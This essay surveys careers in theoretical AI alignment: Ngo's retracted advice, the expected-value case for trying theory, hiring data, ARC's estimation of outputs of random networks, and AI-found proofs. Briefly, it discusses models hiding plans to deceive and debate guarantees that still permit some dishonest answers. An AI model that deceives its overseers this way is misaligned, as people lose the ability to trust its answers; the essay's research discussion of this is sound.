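A more surprising doubt came from an early contributor to agent foundations, whose main result appears in a paper on Löbian cooperation. The paper shows how programs that can read each other's code may cooperate by proving facts about one another. The contributor saw little connection between agent foundations and the AI systems companies are now developing, and described the field as "only" an extremely fun area of mathematics and philosophy. Ngo has argued that the field's leading researchers can best judge its potential, because they can see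 most clearly how a powerful theory might emerge. But people who stay in a field tend to be those who believe in it, so an insider's scepticism is useful evidence.

Other readers asked why a real insight into intelligence wouldn't also help companies build more capable AI. Ngo had intuitions about why agent foundations would favour alignment, but admitted that this was a deep gap in his argument he had yet to bridge.

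Sam, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, pressed Ngo on how anyone can recognise theoretical progress. Sam thought that Ngo overrated his ability to do so through argument alone, which would leave him vulnerable to intellectual fads. He argued that useful applications show which insights are real. Ngo answered that asking only whether a method works yields little information, and that Darwin learned a great deal by studying birds and beetles that others found mundane. Ngo also said that agent foundations "is going great" and that Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski and the researcher known as davidad were making very important progress.

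On what that progress was, Ngo said the intuitions were hard to convey. He noted that he had come around to them gradually himself, and that breakthroughs can take decades to be recognized. This doesn't meet his own 2022 test of a core intuition, though he did promise a curriculum that might help convey them.

Jan Kulveit raised a practical problem from his work with the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, which, much like Ngo, studies agents composed of other agents. At a retreat in early 2023, its members discussed ways to get more out of language models, such as giving them space to write down their reasoning. They kept these ideas to themselves because sharing them might speed up AI development, and continued working on theory. Kulveit reported that they got almost no credit for holding back, and that the group struggled to raise money and keep staff. He added that its funding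 had increased since 2026 and that it was growing reasonably fast.

Ngo replied that communities which reward such restraint will do better in the long run, and that they do not need to be large. He acknowledged that he was recommending sacrifices when he already had money and prestige from OpenAI, and that this should make people more sceptical of his advice. Newcomers without savings have good reason to take that warning seriously.

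### What Ngo has and has not taken back

Ngo has explicitly retracted only his advice to engage with ML's concepts. He has not told newcomers to stop coding or working with neural networks, and several of the people he now praises spend much of their time studying how models behave. Someone could follow his 2023 advice on experiments while distrusting the concepts that usually come with them. The retraction most weakens his advice to find the best available mentor, if necessary outside alignment, because that mentor would probably teach ML's concepts along with the skills.

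His warning about conceptual research also looks weaker, although he has not withdrawn it. In 2026 he praised the early rationalists for developing simple, informal ideas about AGI that other communities could not handle. He also complained that ML theorists had spent decades on whatever was easiest to prove things about. He thought better theory would require them to wrestle with "qualitative and fuzzy ideas for extended periods". That view is hard to reconcile with telling people to presume informal ideas useless until they become code or theorems, unless the advice is only for juniors, as it was in 2023.

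Neither the February post nor the first two parts of his history retracts the claim that success in theory seems to require exceptional skill. Ngo's own career counts slightly against it, since he entered the field without strong mathematics. But he has not yet completed the theory he set out to find, and he came to it after years at two leading AI companies. He also still places his hopes in a few people. When Kulveit objected that most people could not sustain the sacrifices involved, Ngo answered that he was trying to improve "the peak" more than "the mean".

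He has, however, also suggested that agent foundations stayed small because of funders' decisions. In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million and OpenAI $30 million. An Open Philanthropy staff member justified MIRI's share partly by saying that agent foundations had little support among AI researchers and so would attract few newcomers. If funders kept the field small for that reason, its short list of successes is weaker evidence that only exceptional people can do the work.

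## Where the two sides disagree, and the evidence on each point

### Heavy tails and the choice of a career

Ngo thought success was even more heavy-tailed in theory than in other alignment research. For example, suppose 100 people do experiments and each produces 1 unit of value, while another 100 do theory, of whom three produce 50 units each and 97 produce nothing. The theorists average 1.5 units per person, more than the experimenters, but their median is 0.

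A newcomer with a chance p of being one of the few who succeed at theory can expect 50p units from theory and 1 unit from experiments, so theory is better on average when p is above 2%. Heavy tails alone therefore don't justify steering newcomers away from theory. Most newcomers must also have a chance below 2%, or be unable to learn early whether they are among the few.

Learning early whether one is suited to theory makes a large difference. Suppose a newcomer has a 1% chance of being one of the few who succeed at it. They spend the first tenth of their career on theory and produce nothing, but find out for certain whether they are one of those few. If they are, they produce 45 units over the rest of their career. If they aren't, they switch to experiments and produce 0.9. Their expected output is 0.01 × 45 + 0.99 × 0.9, or about 1.34 units, compared with 1 unit from going straight into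 experiments. With a trial this informative, the break-even chance drops from 2% to about 0.23%.

The result also depends on how much a rare success is worth. If it is worth 20 units instead of 50, theory's average falls to 0.6 and the break-even chance without a trial rises to 5%. Ngo argues that even partial success on fundamental problems could matter a great deal, which is a reason to expect a high value, but nobody has measured it.

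MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors for 10 to 12 weeks, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Organisations told MATS that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Theoretical research demands a lot of independence, so a trial of that length probably leaves people with much of their uncertainty about whether they fit.

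80,000 Hours suggests a shorter trial, in which a person reads about a topic for 10 to 100 hours and then spends another 10 to 100 hours trying to have new ideas about it. That is at most five weeks of full-time work. The trial shows whether someone can come up with ideas, though a beginner may need help judging them.

Career data provide little evidence about theory specifically. According to a June announcement on DMANET (2026), a mailing list for researchers in discrete mathematics and algorithms, 80% of MATS alumni from before 2025 work in AI safety or security. That figure doesn't separate theorists from other alumni, and having a job in the field doesn't mean producing something valuable there. A better study would follow everyone who seriously tried theory, including those who gave up, and record what they produced and how early their mentors could predict it.

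### Who can do theory, and how to recognise them

Beginners can test themselves at home against standards that employers have used for empirical work. 80,000 Hours quotes Google DeepMind's safety team as saying it would probably be interested in interviewing anyone who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic wanted to interview people who could add a complex feature to a major machine learning library, or fix a very serious bug in one, with a few weeks' work. The guide's main test for theorists is whether they could have entered a top doctoral programme, which measures mathematical ability but not the ability to choose a useful problem.

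Training programmes look for both philosophical and mathematical skill. For its theory track, MATS wants "serious mathematical maturity", independence and clear writing, and cares more about proven ability to do hard formal work than about background. Abram Demski, who mentors agent foundations fellows there, describes fit as roughly "philosophical skill times mathematical skill". He would consider someone with great philosophical depth and almost no mathematics, but expects they would struggle to produce or evaluate proofs, while a strong mathematician with no philosophy might struggle to see which theorems are worth proving.

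Requiring both mathematical and philosophical skill makes good candidates rare even if neither skill is rare. If one applicant in ten is excellent at mathematics, one in ten is excellent at philosophy, and the skills are unrelated, only one in a hundred is excellent at both. This supports Ngo's claim about rare combinations, although the skills may well be correlated, which would make the combination more common.

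Ngo also mentors MATS fellows. According to *Richard Ngo*, the MATS page describing his stream, the work mainly suits people with a strong mathematical background, which he says he lacked. His main criterion for choosing applicants is "clarity of reasoning". These criteria don't require someone to be exceptional among mathematicians, but they are standards for starting to learn theory, whereas Ngo's claim was about succeeding at it.

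Few people do theoretical alignment research full-time. Arb Research, which publishes an annual review of technical AI safety, gives rough staff estimates for 2025 in its Shallow Review database.

| Research area | Full-time staff | Papers listed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | no estimate | 10 |
| The eight other theory agendas combined | 14–73 | 55 |
| Reverse engineering of networks | 100–200 | 33 |
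| Sparse coding, which splits a network's activity into interpretable features | 50–100 | 44 |
| Learning dynamics, including singular learning theory | 10–50 | 14 |
| Iterative alignment, which adjusts models through training | over 500 | 18 |

The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, and the combined figure for theory may count people twice because some researchers appear under several agendas. Even so, the two interpretability areas, reverse engineering and sparse coding, probably employ several times as many people as the eight theory agendas. This gap could mean that few people can do theory, or that few organisations pay for it.

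Employers have mostly said they need people who carry out experiments. In interviews for MATS's 2024 report, *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, many said they wanted about 50 more "iterators", who develop an existing research agenda, for every one or two "connectors", who create new ones. By late 2025, most technical organisations that MATS interviewed expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine experimental work. Connectors need not be theorists, but this change would favour people who can find their own direction, as theorists must.

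Empirical jobs are also hard for newcomers to get. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June, of which only 6%, about four jobs, were open to people early in their careers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026. The job count leaves out frontier AI companies and unadvertised posts, so the true ratio of fellows to entry-level jobs is less extreme. Still, someone who avoids theory because of its poor odds may now face poor odds in empirical work too. Programmes could find out whom their entry criteria wrongly exclude by admitting some applicants who narrowly miss the mathematical standard and comparing their later work with that of the other fellows.

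### Results that bear on real networks

ARC has produced the most concrete recent result. Developers usually find a network's average output by running it on many random inputs and taking the mean. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated it from the network's weights, without running the network. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next.

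The method starts with inputs that follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) and estimates how each layer changes that distribution. It describes the distribution with numbers called cumulants. The first cumulants are the averages, the second describe spread and correlation, and higher ones measure how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian. The averages at the last layer are the method's answer.

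For a network n units wide with a fixed number of layers, reaching a mean squared error of order ε² takes

sampling: about n²/ε² steps
ARC's method: about n/ε² steps

so ARC's advantage grows in proportion to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions (the rule each unit applies to its input) and fairly small errors. Wu and colleagues also tested the method on networks with four hidden layers, each 256 units wide, that used ReLU, a common activation function outside the proof. It beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

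The method does even better on rare events, which matter most for safety. A developer who tests a model on a million random inputs probably won't see a failure that happens once in 100 million. With about the same amount of computation, ARC's method sometimes estimated probabilities that small to within 30%. ARC hopes to eventually estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train the model until that estimate is acceptably low.

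So far, the method works only on networks with random weights, and ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes the work that remains. Training gives a network structure that departs from a Gaussian in specific ways, and the algorithm would need a way to select which of these departures to track. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the next step to be much harder. On actual hardware, the method often takes longer than sampling, because ARC has made no serious attempt to optimise it. When the researchers used it to train a small network, it did no better than ordinary training.

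ARC introduced the general algorithm in 2022 and attributes the recent improvements to a change of goal. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes the new goal as more concrete and more directly tied to useful applications. Theorists can now check a new idea against a number, much as experimenters do. ARC has also opened the problem to outsiders through a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes, so a newcomer can get quick feedback on this kind of theory without finding a mentor.

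The progress came partly from choosing an easier problem. The talk *Low probability estimation* described earlier work in which methods that look inside a network beat simple sampling. The team then moved to simpler models with random weights. A critic in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* doubted that the approach could reach its real target. Ordinary training pushes a model to represent whatever helps it perform well. ARC's explanations would also have to capture a model's hidden plan to deceive, which may not help performance, and the critic saw no way to do this without wasting effort on countless other irrelevant details.

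Simplex, a research group led by Paul Riechers and Adam Shai, reports in its project description for MATS that networks trained to predict the next symbol in a stream represent the geometry of an ideal predictor's beliefs in their internal activity. For example, if a hidden process with three possible states produces the symbols, the ideal predictor keeps a probability for each state. The three probabilities add up to one, so each set of beliefs corresponds to a point in a triangle. Researchers knew what to look for inside the networks because they had a mathematical account of ideal prediction. Developers cannot yet use the finding to make a model honest.

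Singular learning theory studies learning through the geometry of a network's possible weights. Its local learning coefficient describes how precisely the weights must be set to keep a network's performance. Consider all weight settings near a solution whose loss, the error that training tries to reduce, is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume of these settings shrinks roughly as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

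where λ is the coefficient. In a toy network with a single weight w, a loss of w² gives λ = 1/2 and a loss of w⁴ gives λ = 1/4. The lower value means that a wider range of weights does almost equally well.

Researchers hope that changes in this coefficient during training will reveal when a model is learning something new. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, treats it as an open question whether the coefficient can predict sudden changes in a model's abilities or honesty. The project funds outside research and supported ARC's paper. A convincing test would be to predict a sudden change before a training run and then see whether it happens.

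The same agenda also describes gaps in theoretical guarantees. Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under certain conditions, a form of debate makes an AI system honest in all but a small fraction of cases. If that fraction were one in a thousand, a system that answered a million questions could give a thousand dishonest answers. Proofs that depend on the debaters reaching an equilibrium also hold only if training gets close enough to it, which is a version of Collman's worry about debate. UK AISI asks researchers to study how to limit the damage when the system is dishonest and how to tell whether training has succeeded.

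It also calls for guarantees for agents that could run on the hardware AI companies use. Much existing theory, including some of Kosoy's, concerns idealised learners that no computer could run. Recent theory has started to produce testable claims about networks, but none of these results has yet made a deployed model safer. The clearest sign of progress would be ARC's method beating sampling on a trained network, especially at predicting failures that ordinary testing misses.

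### AI that proves theorems

In 2023, Ngo wrote that theory seemed to require exceptional mathematical skill, among other things. AI has since become extremely good at mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with Anthropic's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Zvi Mowshowitz reported that Alpöge guided the approach until Claude moved far ahead near the end (*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). The proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

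In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (October 2026) described another case, OpenAI's release of an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is expected to do it. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof invents a completely new construction. So AI can contribute original ideas as well as fill in details.

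In both cases, however, people had stated the problem precisely long before AI solved it, whereas alignment theorists are often still looking for the right definition. Lean can verify that a theorem about honest agents follows from its assumptions, but not that the definition of honesty is the one people care about, or that a real network meets the assumptions.

AI has done worse at judging proposals for safety research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) asked models to choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would give about 46 correct answers, give or take about five, so the best model's 55 or so is only weak evidence of any skill. Sarah Wang (November 2026) reran the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* and found two newer models near chance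 and one below it. The test measures the ability to find a good theoretical question only indirectly, because it asks models to compare proposals.

Judging by the proofs and the TASTE scores, the ability to choose the right question may now be scarcer than the ability to prove the answer. In Demski's terms, a newcomer with good philosophical judgement can get much of the mathematics from AI, which also lets a strong mathematician with poor judgement prove irrelevant theorems faster. This would lower the barrier for people who, like Ngo, lack strong mathematics, though they would still need enough to understand what the AI had proved.

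Experience with AI in software engineering gives a reason for caution. According to the MATS interviews, senior engineers get more from AI tools than junior engineers do because they notice badly designed code that juniors often accept. Newcomers to theory could similarly accept bad definitions, and a correct proof might make a bad definition look more convincing. A fair test would give newcomers with modest mathematical training the best AI provers and have experienced theorists judge their work without knowing who wrote it.
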